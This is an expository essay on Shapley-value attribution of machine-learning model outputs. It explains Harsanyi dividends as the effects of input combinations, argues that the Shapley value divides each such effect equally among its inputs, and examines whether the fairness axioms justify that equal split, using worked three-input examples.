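# The Shapley value as an equal division of combination effects, and whether that makes it a fair and causal attribution of model outputs

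## How a model's output becomes a game between its inputs

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing what a group of players earns together among its members. Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953 as a contribution to cooperative game theory, which studies groups able to make binding agreements. Since about 2010, machine learning researchers have used the same rule to divide a predictive model's output among its inputs, treating the inputs as the players and the output as the earnings.

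The task is called the attribution problem. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, define it as distributing a model's prediction score for one input over the features of that input. In their example of a model that makes loan decisions, the attribution to a feature such as income measures how much that feature influenced the decision on one applicant. Measuring how much income matters to the model across all applicants is a separate problem with its own methods.

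The quantity to divide is usually the difference between two predictions. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) opens with the example of a passenger on the Titanic. The model predicts a 32% chance of survival without any information about her, and 67% given her sex, age and ticket class. An explanation has to account for the difference of 35 percentage points. Being female raised the prediction, travelling third class lowered it, and being an adult lowered it slightly, so attributions can be negative as well as positive.

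### Coalitions, masking and the value function

In a linear model, the output is easy to divide among the inputs, because each input adds its own term and the terms do not affect one another. In most models in current use, what one input adds depends on which others are present, and the only way to find out is to compare outputs with and without it, for different combinations of the other inputs.

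A coalition is a set of inputs that the analyst treats as present while treating all the others as absent. A model with n inputs has 2ⁿ coalitions, including the empty one and the full one. A trained model needs a number for every input, so the analyst masks the absent inputs by replacing their actual values. The simplest replacement is a fixed value, called the baseline value. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the common choices, including zero, the population mean and, for images, a blurred version of the picture. To mask the loan applicant's income, for instance, the analyst could substitute the average income and run the model again.

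The value function v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in coalition S keep their actual values and the analyst masks the rest. Instead of using a single replacement for the masked inputs, the analyst can average the output over many replacements. There is more than one way to take that average, so the same prediction can receive different attributions. In work from 2009, Štrumbelj, Kononenko and a colleague retrained the classifier from scratch on each subset of features instead of masking inputs. This avoids having to choose replacement values, but it means that every coalition has its own model.

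The choice of v matters a great deal because the Shapley calculation uses only the 2ⁿ numbers v(S), so the model affects the result only through them. Sarpong and Commey say the value function is often the most consequential modelling choice in this family of methods.

### A model with three inputs

Take a model with inputs A, B and C, and suppose that running it on every coalition gives these outputs:

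| Coalition | none | A | B | C | AB | AC | BC | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 12 |

The output to explain is 12, and the model returns 0 when every input is masked, so there are 12 units to divide among the inputs. Input B alone leaves the output at 0. When A is present, adding B raises the output from 2 to 8, much as the word "very" has no sentiment of its own but strengthens "good".

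The marginal contribution of an input i to a coalition S is v(S with i) minus v(S), the change in v when i joins. An input has one marginal contribution for each coalition that excludes it, so A has four. It adds 2 to the empty coalition, 8 to B alone, 2 to C alone, and 11 to B and C together.

One could credit each input with what it adds alone, which gives A 2, B 0 and C 1. These credits add up to 3 and leave 9 units of the output unassigned. One could instead remove each input from the full set and credit it with the drop in output, which gives A 11, B 9 and C 4. These credits add up to 24, twice the full output of 12, because this method counts each joint effect once for every input involved in it.

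Štrumbelj and Kononenko describe two earlier general-purpose methods that used the removal rule, ignoring one feature value at a time and recording how the prediction changed. Their counterexample is the expression (1 OR 1). If either value is hidden, the answer is still certainly 1, so the rule treats both values as irrelevant, although together they settle the answer. The rule therefore gives redundant inputs no credit, while in the three-input model it double-counts the credit for inputs that depend on each other.

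### The Shapley formula

Shapley's solution is to average over all the circumstances in which an input might join. Imagine that the inputs arrive one at a time, in some order, and that each receives its marginal contribution to the coalition it finds on arrival. Three inputs can arrive in six orders:

| Order of arrival | A receives | B receives | C receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2 | 6 | 4 |
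| A, C, B | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| B, A, C | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| B, C, A | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| C, B, A | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The Shapley values are 6 for A, 4 for B and 2 for C. Each row adds up to 12, the total change in output from the empty coalition to the full one, so the averages also add up to 12. No single order can serve as a general rule, because the credit depends on the order and the table of outputs gives no reason to prefer one over another. In the first order, B is credited with 6 for joining A, while in the third, A is credited with 8 for joining B.

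The other standard form runs over coalitions instead of orders. The Shapley value of input i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The weight in the first bracket comes straight from the arrival story. It is the share of all n! orders in which exactly the members of S come before i: they can arrange themselves in |S|! ways, and the inputs that follow i in (n − |S| − 1)! ways. With three inputs the weight is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each coalition of one, and 1/3 for the coalition of two. For A this gives 2/3 + 8/6 + 2/6 + 11/3 = 6, as before.

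*Beyond Shapley Values* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier, 2025) presents the weighting in a more readable form, which averages an input's marginal contributions within each coalition size and then averages those results across sizes. Input A adds 2 to the empty coalition, an average of 5 to a coalition of one, and 11 to the coalition of two, so its Shapley value is the mean of these, 6. Each coalition size therefore gets the same total weight. In a model with many inputs, there are vastly more middle-sized coalitions than very small or very large ones, so each middle-sized coalition gets correspondingly little weight.

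The (1 OR 1) case now gets a sensible result. If each hidden value is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the expected answer with both hidden is 3/4. Revealing either value raises it to 1, so the first value revealed gets 1/4 and the second gets nothing. Each value comes first in half the orders, so each gets 1/8 on average, and the two shares add up to the 1/4 difference between the expected answer and the actual one.

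Averaging over every order of arrival takes a lot of computation. Sundararajan and Najmi use a model of diabetes progression with only ten features, which can form 1,024 coalitions and arrive in more than 3.6 million orders. Each further input doubles the number of coalitions. In practice, analysts estimate the average from a random sample of orders, as Štrumbelj and Kononenko proposed in 2010.

A third formula for the Shapley value splits the output into one effect for every combination of inputs and divides each effect equally among the inputs in that combination. It is less common in software but central to what follows.

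### Four axioms

The usual argument for the Shapley value rests on four conditions, or axioms, that a division ought to meet. In the vocabulary of inputs and outputs they are:

- Efficiency: the attributions add up to v(all inputs) minus v(no inputs).
- Symmetry: two inputs with identical marginal contributions to every coalition receive equal attributions.
- Null player (or dummy): an input that never changes v receives zero.
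- Additivity: the attribution for a sum of two games is the sum of the attributions for each.

Shapley proved that exactly one rule satisfies all the axioms for every possible v. In the example, input B changes nothing by itself, but it changes v whenever A is present, so the null player axiom does not require B to get zero.

### From bargaining to explanation

Shapley's 1953 paper was concerned with the value of playing a game rather than with explanation. It proposed that this value could be expressed as a number, according to *Introduction to the Shapley value* (1988), the opening chapter of a volume in his honour. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967), Shapley describes that number as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. His v(S) is the amount that the members of a coalition S can be sure of winning whatever everyone else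 does, and he assumes that players can freely transfer something like money among themselves.

One of Shapley's examples is a market in gloves. Suppose two players own a right glove each and a third owns a left glove. A pair sells for a dollar, and a single glove is worth nothing. If the players arrive in random order, the owner of the left glove completes a pair unless she arrives first, so her value is 2/3 of a dollar, and the other two get 1/6 each. Under pure competition, the owners of the right gloves would undercut each other until a right glove was worth nothing. Shapley interprets the result as giving the crowded side of the market some credit for its bargaining power, though not much.

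Statisticians used the Shapley value before anyone explained single predictions with it. According to Sundararajan and Najmi, early uses divided a linear regression's goodness of fit among its variables by refitting the regression on each subset of them. This measures importance over a whole data set. Štrumbelj and Kononenko later divided individual predictions among feature values. They gave each feature value an equal share of every interaction it takes part in, then proved that the result was the Shapley value of a game.

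The approach became widely known through Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations). A precursor, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), had set out to extend the method of Štrumbelj and his colleagues. In the 2017 paper, Lundberg and Lee described a class of explanation methods that express a prediction as a sum of contributions from its features, and showed that it includes six existing methods. They argued that the uniqueness result from game theory holds for the entire class, so that only Shapley values satisfy the axioms. This gave practitioners who accepted the axioms a reason to prefer Shapley values over the alternatives.

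The mathematics carries over from players to inputs without change, but its interpretation may not. Shapley's glove owners have interests and can refuse to trade, and v(S) is what a group S of them could secure on its own. An input has no claim on the output and cannot leave with a share of it. Il Idrissi and colleagues warn that several core concepts of cooperative game theory may be irrelevant or misleading when features replace players. Yet researchers kept the language of fairness when they applied the formula to models. Štrumbelj and Kononenko already wrote of dividing the change in a prediction among the feature values in a way that is "fair to their contributions". Quanshi Zhang, a computer scientist at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and his colleagues go further and hold both that the division is fair and that the effects being divided are causal.

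Whether the division is fair and whether the things divided are causal effects are separate questions. In the three-input model, A and B together produce 6 units that neither produces alone, and the claim that each should get 3 needs an argument. Sarpong and Commey reserve the term "causal effect" for what would happen to the prediction under an outside intervention on a feature, and hold that most attribution methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference distribution. But masking an input and rerunning the model is also a kind of intervention, since the analyst changes the input and observes the output. Whether v(AB) − v(A) is then a fact about the model, the data, or applicants and their incomes depends on what the analyst substitutes for the absent inputs.

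## Splitting the output into effects of combinations and dividing each equally

In the three-input model, 6 units of the output come only from A and B in combination. The economist John Harsanyi introduced a measure of such joint effects in 1959, and game theorists now call it the Harsanyi dividend. If each coalition's dividend is divided equally among its inputs, an input's Shapley value is the sum of its shares. Zhang's group calls the dividend the causal effect of a combination of inputs.

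### The Harsanyi dividend

The dividend I(S) of a coalition S is the part of v(S) that the smaller coalitions inside S do not already account for:

I(S) = v(S) − Σ I(L),

where the sum runs over every coalition L that lies inside S and is smaller than S. The definition is recursive, so the calculation starts with the empty coalition and works upwards by size. The dividend of the empty coalition is the output with every input masked, which is 0 in the example. No input receives a share of it, and for this reason the attributions add up to v(all inputs) minus v(no inputs) rather than to v(all inputs).

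Each single input's dividend is then what it adds alone. The dividend of A and B together is 8 − 2 − 0 = 6, and the dividend of all three inputs is 12 − (2 + 0 + 1 + 6 + 0 + 0) = 3.

| Coalition | A | B | C | AB | AC | BC | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v(S) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 12 |
| I(S) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The dividend of AC is zero because A and C together give the sum of what they give separately, 2 + 1 = 3. A dividend is negative when a combination gives less than the total of the dividends of the smaller combinations within it, as happens with redundant inputs.

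A three-way dividend is the change in the joint effect of two inputs when the third is present instead of masked. While C is masked, the joint effect of A and B is 6. If C is present throughout, their joint effect is v(ABC) − v(AC) − v(BC) + v(C) = 12 − 3 − 1 + 1 = 9. The difference, 3, is the dividend of ABC, and it measures how much C strengthens the combination of A and B. It is also how much A strengthens the combination of B and C, which have a joint effect of 0 without A and 3 with it. The dividend is the same whichever input is treated as strengthening the other two.

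Substituting the recursion into itself until only outputs remain gives an explicit formula:

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |L|) v(L),

where the sum now includes every coalition L inside S, from the empty one to S itself. The sign is plus when L lacks an even number of the members of S and minus when it lacks an odd number. For ABC, this gives 12 − 8 − 3 − 1 + 2 + 0 + 1 − 0 = 3, as before.

### Adding the dividends back together

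The dividends of all the coalitions inside S, including S itself, add up to v(S). The recursive definition guarantees this, because it sets I(S) to whatever remainder makes the sum come out right. The explicit formula leads to the same result by cancellation. Suppose one writes out every dividend inside S as an alternating sum and adds them all up. The output v(L) then appears once for every coalition that contains L and lies inside S. If S has d more members than L, there are (d choose k) such coalitions with k more members than L, and each contributes v(L) with the sign (−1)^k. The total coefficient of v(L) is therefore

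Σ (−1)^k (d choose k) = (1 − 1)^d,

which is 0 unless d = 0. Only v(S) survives. In the example, v(A) enters I(A) and I(ABC) with a plus sign and I(AB) and I(AC) with a minus sign, so it drops out of the total for ABC.

The transformation from v to I is a Möbius inversion. It loses no information, since the 2ⁿ dividends and the 2ⁿ outputs determine each other. *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2021) proves that no other assignment of numbers to coalitions reproduces the output on every masked input in this way. The proof is by induction on coalition size. The empty coalition has only one possible value, and once the values for all the smaller coalitions inside S are fixed, a single equation fixes the value for S.

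Ren and her colleagues call an explanation faithful if it matches the model on all 2ⁿ masked versions of an input, and the dividends do. But dividends computed from any table of 2ⁿ numbers, even random ones, would match that table exactly, because the inversion works for every v. We therefore learn nothing from the exact match about how a particular network computes its output. We would learn more if we found that a few dividends were enough to approximate the network, which is an empirical question.

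### Why the Shapley value is an equal division of the dividends

The identity that connects the two ideas is

φ(i) = Σ I(S) / |S|,

where the sum runs over every coalition S that contains input i. Harsanyi proved it for games, and Ren and colleagues set out a proof for models in three steps. It starts from the version of the Shapley formula that averages first within each coalition size m and then over the n possible sizes, from 0 to n − 1.

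First, they replace the outputs with dividends. The output v(S with i) is the sum of all the dividends inside S with i, and v(S) is the sum of those that do not involve i. Subtracting one from the other leaves

v(S with i) − v(S) = Σ I(L with i),

where L runs over all the coalitions inside S. When B joins A and C, for instance, its marginal contribution is I(B) + I(AB) + I(BC) + I(ABC) = 0 + 6 + 0 + 3 = 9, which agrees with the table of arrivals.

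They then exchange the order of the sums. Instead of going through the coalitions S and listing the dividends that each one brings in, they go through the dividends and count the coalitions that bring in each one. Let L have ℓ members, none of them i. The dividend I(L with i) is part of i's marginal contribution to S exactly when S contains L. There are (n − 1 choose m) coalitions of size m that exclude i, and (n − 1 − ℓ choose m − ℓ) of them contain L. The total weight on I(L with i) is therefore

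(1/n) Σ (n − 1 − ℓ choose m − ℓ) / (n − 1 choose m),

with m running from ℓ to n − 1.

The last step is to simplify this sum. Ren and colleagues do so by writing the binomial coefficients as integrals, but there is a shorter way that needs only factorials. Written out, each ratio in the sum equals (m choose ℓ) / (n − 1 choose ℓ). The numerators, added from m = ℓ to m = n − 1, come to (n choose ℓ + 1) by a standard identity. The whole sum is then

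(n choose ℓ + 1) / (n − 1 choose ℓ) = n / (ℓ + 1).

The factor 1/n in front cancels the n and leaves a weight of 1/(ℓ + 1). Since L with i has ℓ + 1 members, the weight is one divided by the size of that coalition, as in the identity.

In the example, the shares are:

- A: 2 + 6/2 + 0/2 + 3/3 = 6
- B: 0 + 6/2 + 0/2 + 3/3 = 4
- C: 1 + 0/2 + 0/2 + 3/3 = 2

These are the Shapley values that came from averaging over the six orders of arrival.

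The orders of arrival also show why the shares are equal. When inputs arrive one by one, the last member of a coalition to arrive receives the coalition's whole dividend. In the order A, B, C, input B completes AB and receives 6 units, and C then receives its own 1 unit and the 3 units of ABC. Each of the |S| members of a coalition comes last in the same number of orders, so each receives the dividend in a fraction 1/|S| of them. The equality comes from giving every order the same weight, not from measuring how A and B produce their 6 units together.

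### Equal within a coalition, not across coalitions

A second paper from the same group, by Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, describes the Shapley value as "uniformly allocating" the effect of each pattern to all its variables. It would be easy to take this to mean that every effect an input takes part in counts equally towards its attribution. In fact "uniformly" refers to the members of one coalition, and the size of the share changes from one coalition to another. An input gets the whole of its own effect, half of a two-input effect and a tenth of a ten-input effect. (The formulas in both papers have the weight 1/(|S| + 1) because S there stands for the other members of the coalition, without i.)

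Suppose a combination of two words contributes 10 units to a sentiment model's output, and a combination of ten other words contributes another 10. The Shapley value adds 5 units to the attribution of each word in the first combination and 1 unit to each word in the second. The ten words still receive 10 units between them, but masking any one of them would remove all 10, so a word can have a small attribution even though a large part of the output depends on its presence.

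The division also discards information. A model that simply added 6 for A, 4 for B and 2 for C would have the same Shapley values as the example, but no joint effects. An analyst could distinguish the two models using the dividends, but not using the Shapley values alone.

Some other attribution rules are also weighted sums of the dividends. The Banzhaf value, which comes from the study of voting power, averages an input's marginal contributions over all 2ⁿ⁻¹ coalitions that exclude it, giving each coalition the same weight. An input's marginal contribution to a coalition includes the dividend of S only if that coalition already contains the other |S| − 1 members of S. A random coalition contains each of them with probability 1/2, so the dividend's weight is 1/2^(|S| − 1). *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* (Zheng, Deng and Zhang, 2025) proves this and the corresponding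 result for the Shapley value.

| | Weight of I(S), by size 1, 2, 3 | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1, 1/2, 1/3 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 12 |
| Banzhaf value | 1, 1/2, 1/4 | 5.75 | 3.75 | 1.75 | 11.25 |

The Shapley and Banzhaf values divide the effects of single inputs and pairs in the same way. For the three-way effect of 3 units, the Banzhaf value gives each input a quarter instead of a third, leaving 0.75 units unassigned. The unassigned share grows with the number of inputs. In a ten-input effect, the inputs would together receive 10/512 of the effect, or about 2%. The Banzhaf value therefore fails the efficiency axiom in general, while the Shapley value satisfies it because its shares of each dividend add up to one.

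Unequal shares can also add up to one. *Unveil Sources of Uncertainty* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of rules, the Harsanyi set, which use different non-negative weights to divide each dividend completely among the inputs in its coalition. All of them satisfy efficiency, and the Shapley value is the one with equal weights. Equal shares therefore need a justification other than the need to account for the whole output.

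The dividends can also score a pair of inputs. The Shapley interaction index, a standard measure of how strongly inputs combine, gives the pair AB its own 6 units plus half of the 3-unit three-way effect, for a total of 7.5. Ren and colleagues show that the index treats the pair as a single member when it divides larger effects. It therefore splits the three-way effect equally between AB and C, so the pair gets 1.5 units rather than the 2 that A and B would receive together as separate inputs.

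### AND effects and OR effects

A dividend is present only when every input in its coalition is present, so it works like a logical AND. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, the phrase "raining cats and dogs" has an effect that pushes a language model towards the meaning "heavy rain", and masking any of the four words removes that effect.

AND effects are an awkward way to describe redundancy. In the (1 OR 1) example, where either value is enough to raise the expected answer by 1/4, the dividends are 1/4 for each value alone and −1/4 for the pair. The negative dividend corrects for counting the same 1/4 twice. A simpler description is a single effect of 1/4 that appears when at least one of the two values is known. Similarly, Zheng and colleagues treat "boring" and "disappointing" in a film review as sharing one negative effect, which disappears only if both words are masked.

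To allow for effects of both kinds, they split the output on each coalition L into two parts:

v_and(L) = 0.5 v(L) + γ(L) and v_or(L) = 0.5 v(L) − γ(L).

The numbers γ(L) are free, and the two parts add up to v(L) whatever they are. The AND effects are the ordinary dividends of v_and:

I_and(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |L|) v_and(L).

The OR effects use the complementary coalitions, because an OR effect disappears only when all its members are absent:

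I_or(S) = −Σ (−1)^(|S| − |L|) v_or(all inputs except L).

Both sums run over the coalitions L inside S. With every input in S present and the rest masked, the output equals v(no inputs) plus the AND effects of all the non-empty coalitions inside S, plus the OR effects of all the coalitions that share at least one member with S. The Shapley value again divides everything equally:

φ(i) = Σ [I_and(S) + I_or(S)] / |S|,

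summed over the coalitions that contain i.

The OR effects have the same weights as the AND effects, because an OR effect appears when the first member of its coalition arrives, and each of the |S| members is first in the same share of orders. So dividing the AND effects equally gives the Shapley value for v_and, and dividing the OR effects equally gives the Shapley value for v_or. The Shapley formula is a weighted sum of outputs, so the values for the two parts add up to the value for v. The choice of γ doesn't change this total, because it adds an amount to one part and takes the same amount from the other.

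Three ways of splitting the (1 OR 1) case illustrate this:

| Split of v | AND effect of each value alone | AND effect of the pair | OR effect of the pair | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AND | 1/4 | −1/4 | 0 | 1/8 |
| Half and half (γ = 0) | 1/8 | −1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| All OR | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 |

Zheng and colleagues choose γ with an optimisation method that favours splits with few and small effects, which here would select the bottom row. Preferring short descriptions is reasonable, but all three rows reproduce the outputs exactly, so the list of effects depends partly on how the analyst chooses to describe the model. The Shapley values are the same for all such descriptions, so they cannot show which one is closest to what the model does.

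### The cost of computing the dividends

Computing a single dividend I(S) requires the model's outputs for all 2^|S| coalitions inside S. Computing all the dividends requires the outputs for all 2ⁿ coalitions, which means more than a million runs for 20 inputs and more than a billion for 30. Rewriting the Shapley value in terms of dividends does not reduce the number of runs for an ordinary model, because the analyst still needs the same outputs.

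An exact calculation can take even more computation, because the identity holds for any value function, including some that are slow to evaluate. Il Idrissi and colleagues apply it to the width of a model's prediction interval to find out which features make a prediction uncertain. They train a separate model for each subset of features, so an exact calculation for n features requires training 2ⁿ models.

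A different approach is to design the network so that its dividends are available without any masking. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023), in *HarsanyiNet*, did this with an architecture in which each internal neuron represents one AND effect. Every such neuron, or Harsanyi unit, has a receptive field, which is the set of inputs that can influence it. The design has to meet two conditions:

- Inputs outside the receptive field never change the unit's activation.
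- Masking any input inside the receptive field sets the activation to zero.

A unit like this, treated as its own game, has only one non-zero dividend, which belongs to the unit's receptive field and equals its activation. The network's output is a weighted sum of all the units' activations, so the dividend of a coalition S is the weighted sum of the activations of the units whose receptive field is exactly S. A single run on the unmasked input produces all of these activations.

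The equal-split identity then gives the attributions. Suppose a network that predicts income has a unit whose receptive field consists of age, occupation and marital status. If the unit's activation is z and its output weight is w, it adds wz/3 to the attribution of each of the three inputs. Summing these shares over all units gives exact Shapley values and takes negligible computation compared with the run itself.

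To meet the two conditions, Chen and colleagues arrange the units in successive blocks. Each unit has children, which are selected units from earlier blocks, and computes a weighted sum of them. It multiplies the sum by 1 if all its children are active and by 0 otherwise, then replaces negative values with zero. The receptive field of a unit is the union of its children's receptive fields. If the analyst masks an input, the units that use it directly switch off, and so do all later units that depend on them. Training determines each unit's children and weights.

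Chen and colleagues checked the results against brute-force calculations on three tabular data sets with 8 to 12 inputs and on two image data sets. For the images, they treated 12 randomly chosen variables in the foreground as the inputs and left everything else unmasked. The errors were about 2 × 10⁻⁸ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, which is rounding error. On the tabular data, the errors were 0.70 to 1.31 for DeepSHAP and 0.27 to 0.53 for FastSHAP, two approximation methods that also need only one run. Sampling methods typically needed thousands of runs to become reasonably accurate.

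The shallow version of ShapNet, an earlier architecture, gives exact Shapley values but allows only a few inputs to interact, and it correctly classified 20% of the images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The deep version reached 74% but does not guarantee exact values. HarsanyiNet reached 89% with exact values. On the tabular data, the differences in accuracy were much smaller, and the deep ShapNet was slightly ahead on two of the three sets.

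HarsanyiNet works only for networks built to its design, so it does not help with a model that is already trained. The design also limits what a network can represent, because the network can have no more distinct effects than units. The version for tabular data has 300 units, while the 12 inputs of its census data set form 4,095 non-empty coalitions. Chen and colleagues argue that this is enough because trained networks use few combinations. They computed every dividend for several ordinary networks and found most close to zero. Ren and colleagues similarly report that 10 to 100 effects are usually enough to approximate a network's output on a given input.

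The exactness holds for one value function, in which the baseline value is zero. In the image version, the inputs are positions in a feature map computed by an ordinary convolutional layer, and the attributions divide the output exactly among these positions rather than among pixels. Each position combines information from a patch of neighbouring pixels.

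## What the fairness axioms establish

The usual justification for dividing each dividend equally is Shapley's theorem that no other rule satisfies all four axioms. Its short proof shows which axiom each part of the result depends on.

### The uniqueness proof

For a coalition T, the unanimity game u_T is the value function that equals 1 if every member of T is present and 0 otherwise. Every value function is a constant plus a sum of unanimity games, each multiplied by the dividend of its coalition:

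v(S) = v(no inputs) + Σ I(T) u_T(S),

where the sum runs over all non-empty coalitions T. This restates the fact that the dividends inside S add up to v(S), since u_T(S) is 1 exactly when T lies inside S. For the three-input model,

v = 2u_A + u_C + 6u_AB + 3u_ABC.

In the game 6u_AB alone, any rule that satisfies all four axioms gives input C zero by the null player axiom, because C never changes the output. By efficiency, A and B receive 6 between them. Each adds 6 if the other is present and nothing if it is absent, so by symmetry they receive 3 each. The same steps give each member of T the amount I(T)/|T| for any dividend I(T), positive or negative. By additivity, the attributions for v are the sums of the attributions for the separate games. The constant v(no inputs) makes no difference, because every input is a null player in a game whose output never changes.

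Only the equal split of the dividends can therefore satisfy the axioms. It does satisfy them because the shares of each dividend add up to one, every dividend that involves a null player is zero, inputs with identical marginal contributions have matching dividends, and adding two games adds their dividends.

Additivity allows each dividend to be divided separately, the null player axiom gives nothing to inputs outside the coalition, efficiency requires the whole dividend to be distributed, and symmetry makes the shares equal. But symmetry has this effect only in combination with additivity. No two inputs in the three-input model have identical marginal contributions (A adds 2 to the empty coalition, B adds 0 and C adds 1), so applying the symmetry axiom directly to v does not restrict the result. A and B are interchangeable only in the game 6u_AB, which the proof constructs. Someone can therefore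 agree that interchangeable inputs deserve equal credit without yet agreeing that A and B should share these 6 units equally.

### Dropping one axiom at a time

Weber (1988), in *Probabilistic values for games*, examined how each axiom narrows the set of possible rules. All four are necessary. For each one, there is a rule that satisfies the other three and gives different attributions in the three-input model:

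| Axiom dropped | Rule | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Shapley value | 6 | 4 | 2 | 12 |
| Additivity | Equal division among all inputs that are not null players | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| Null player | What each input adds alone, plus an equal share of the rest | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Efficiency | Banzhaf value | 5.75 | 3.75 | 1.75 | 11.25 |
| Symmetry | Each dividend to its last member in the order A, B, C | 2 | 6 | 4 | 12 |

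The null player axiom is the easiest to defend. Equal surplus, the rule in the table that breaks it, first gives A, B and C the 2, 0 and 1 units they add alone and then divides the other 9 equally. Under this rule, a fourth input that had no effect on the model's output would receive 2.25 units. The case for efficiency depends more on the purpose of the attribution. Neyman, Dubey and Weber characterised the rules that remain without it, and they regarded it as a natural requirement when the aim is fair division.

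Without symmetry, the proof still works up to its last step. The members of each coalition receive its whole dividend, but the remaining axioms don't determine how they split it. Rules that split each dividend in fixed, non-negative shares make up the Harsanyi set. The last row of the table is an example, and it gives the attributions for the single order of arrival A, B, C.

Shapley considered unequal shares in his 1953 doctoral thesis, to allow for differences between players such as bargaining ability. His weighted values give each player a fixed positive weight and divide each coalition's dividend in proportion to its members' weights. Kalai and Samet (1987), in *On weighted Shapley values*, extended the family to allow weights of zero. If A has weight 2 and B and C each have weight 1, A receives two-thirds of the dividend of AB and half of the dividend of ABC, and the attributions to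 A, B and C become 7.5, 2.75 and 1.75. Model inputs have no bargaining ability, so an analyst would need another reason to weight them unequally.

Another way to drop symmetry is to change the probabilities of the orders of arrival. The resulting rules form the Weber set. For example, if the orders A, B, C and C, B, A each have probability 1/2, the attributions are 6.5, 3 and 2.5. Asymmetric Shapley values, which use only orders that place causes before their effects, belong to this set. Il Idrissi and colleagues point out that the Shapley value corresponds to the maximum-entropy distribution, which assumes the least about which orders matter. This is a reason to choose equal weights only when no other information is available.

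Every rule in the Weber set is also in the Harsanyi set, because under a Weber rule an input's share of a coalition's dividend is the probability that it arrives last among the coalition's members. The reverse is not true, and some rules in the Harsanyi set give strange results. In Shapley's glove market, one player owns a left glove and two others own a right glove each. The left-glove owner and either right-glove owner form a coalition with a dividend of 1. The coalition of all three has a dividend of −1, because the single left glove can complete only one pair. A rule in the Harsanyi set could give both positive dividends to the left-glove owner and the negative one to one of the right-glove owners. The left-glove owner would then receive 2 and that right-glove owner −1, even though adding a right-glove owner never reduces what a coalition can earn.

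Khmelnitskaya (1999), in *Marginalist and Efficient Values for TU Games*, identified the conditions that rule out such results. An input's attribution must depend only on its own marginal contributions and must not fall when they rise, and the attribution rule must satisfy efficiency and the null player axiom. The rules that meet these conditions are exactly the Weber set.

Zhang's own group has proposed a standard of fairness that does not include symmetry. In *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023) rewrote fourteen methods as ways to allocate the effects of single inputs and of combinations of inputs. They then judged the methods by whether an input receives all of its own effect, whether a joint effect goes only to the inputs involved, and whether those inputs receive all of it. The Shapley value meets all three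 criteria, but so do Integrated Gradients, which averages the model's gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, and DeepLIFT Rescale, which passes credit back through the layers of a network.

Methods that meet Deng and colleagues' standard of faithfulness can still divide the same output differently. For example, in the model f = x²y with a baseline of zero for both inputs, masking either input reduces the output to zero, so the Shapley value gives each input half of the output. Integrated Gradients gives x two-thirds and y one-third, because the output responds more steeply to x along the line from the baseline to the actual input. The Shapley value cannot reflect this difference, because the table of v(S) contains no outputs for intermediate values.

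### The objection to additivity

Additivity has attracted more criticism than the other axioms. In Shapley's setting, adding two games has a natural meaning, since the same players might take part in both. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) argues that the sum of two games is not especially meaningful when the players are features. The paper quotes Osborne and Rubinstein's game theory textbook, which calls the axiom "not nearly so innocent as the other two".

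They grant that additivity suits additive models. In a linear model with independent inputs, an input's Shapley value is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean, which matches how people usually read such a model. The equal division in the second row of the table would give the same attribution to every input that differs from its mean. But the Shapley value is as uninformative as equal division when the model is a product of d independent inputs with mean zero. The expected output is zero unless every input is known, so each input receives 1/d of the output. If the inputs are 1, 2 and 10, the output is 20 and each gets 20/3. Raising the first input by one unit would add 20 to the output, while raising the last by one unit would add only 2.

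The second result, however, follows from symmetry and efficiency without additivity. The three inputs have identical marginal contributions in v itself, so these two axioms require equal attributions. To distinguish the inputs, an analyst would have to use a different v, give up symmetry, or use a method that measures something different, such as the gradient.

Adding games has a natural meaning, despite the complaint that it has none, when a model averages several others, as a random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. Under additivity, the forest's attributions are the averages of its trees' attributions. *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) showed that the proof does not need unrelated models at all. To characterise the Shapley value of a single game v, the axioms need to hold only for v's subgames and for the sums and differences of these. Here, a subgame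 is the same model with some inputs permanently masked. The game 6u_AB, for example, is the subgame with only C masked, minus the subgame in which only A can be present, minus the one in which only B can be present, plus the constant output with everything masked.

A stronger reply is that the theorem does not need additivity. Peyton Young proved in 1985 that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and monotonicity. Monotonicity means that if v changes so that an input's marginal contribution to every coalition rises or stays the same, the input's attribution must not fall. If an input has the same marginal contributions in two games, this condition applies in both directions, so the input must receive the same attribution in both.

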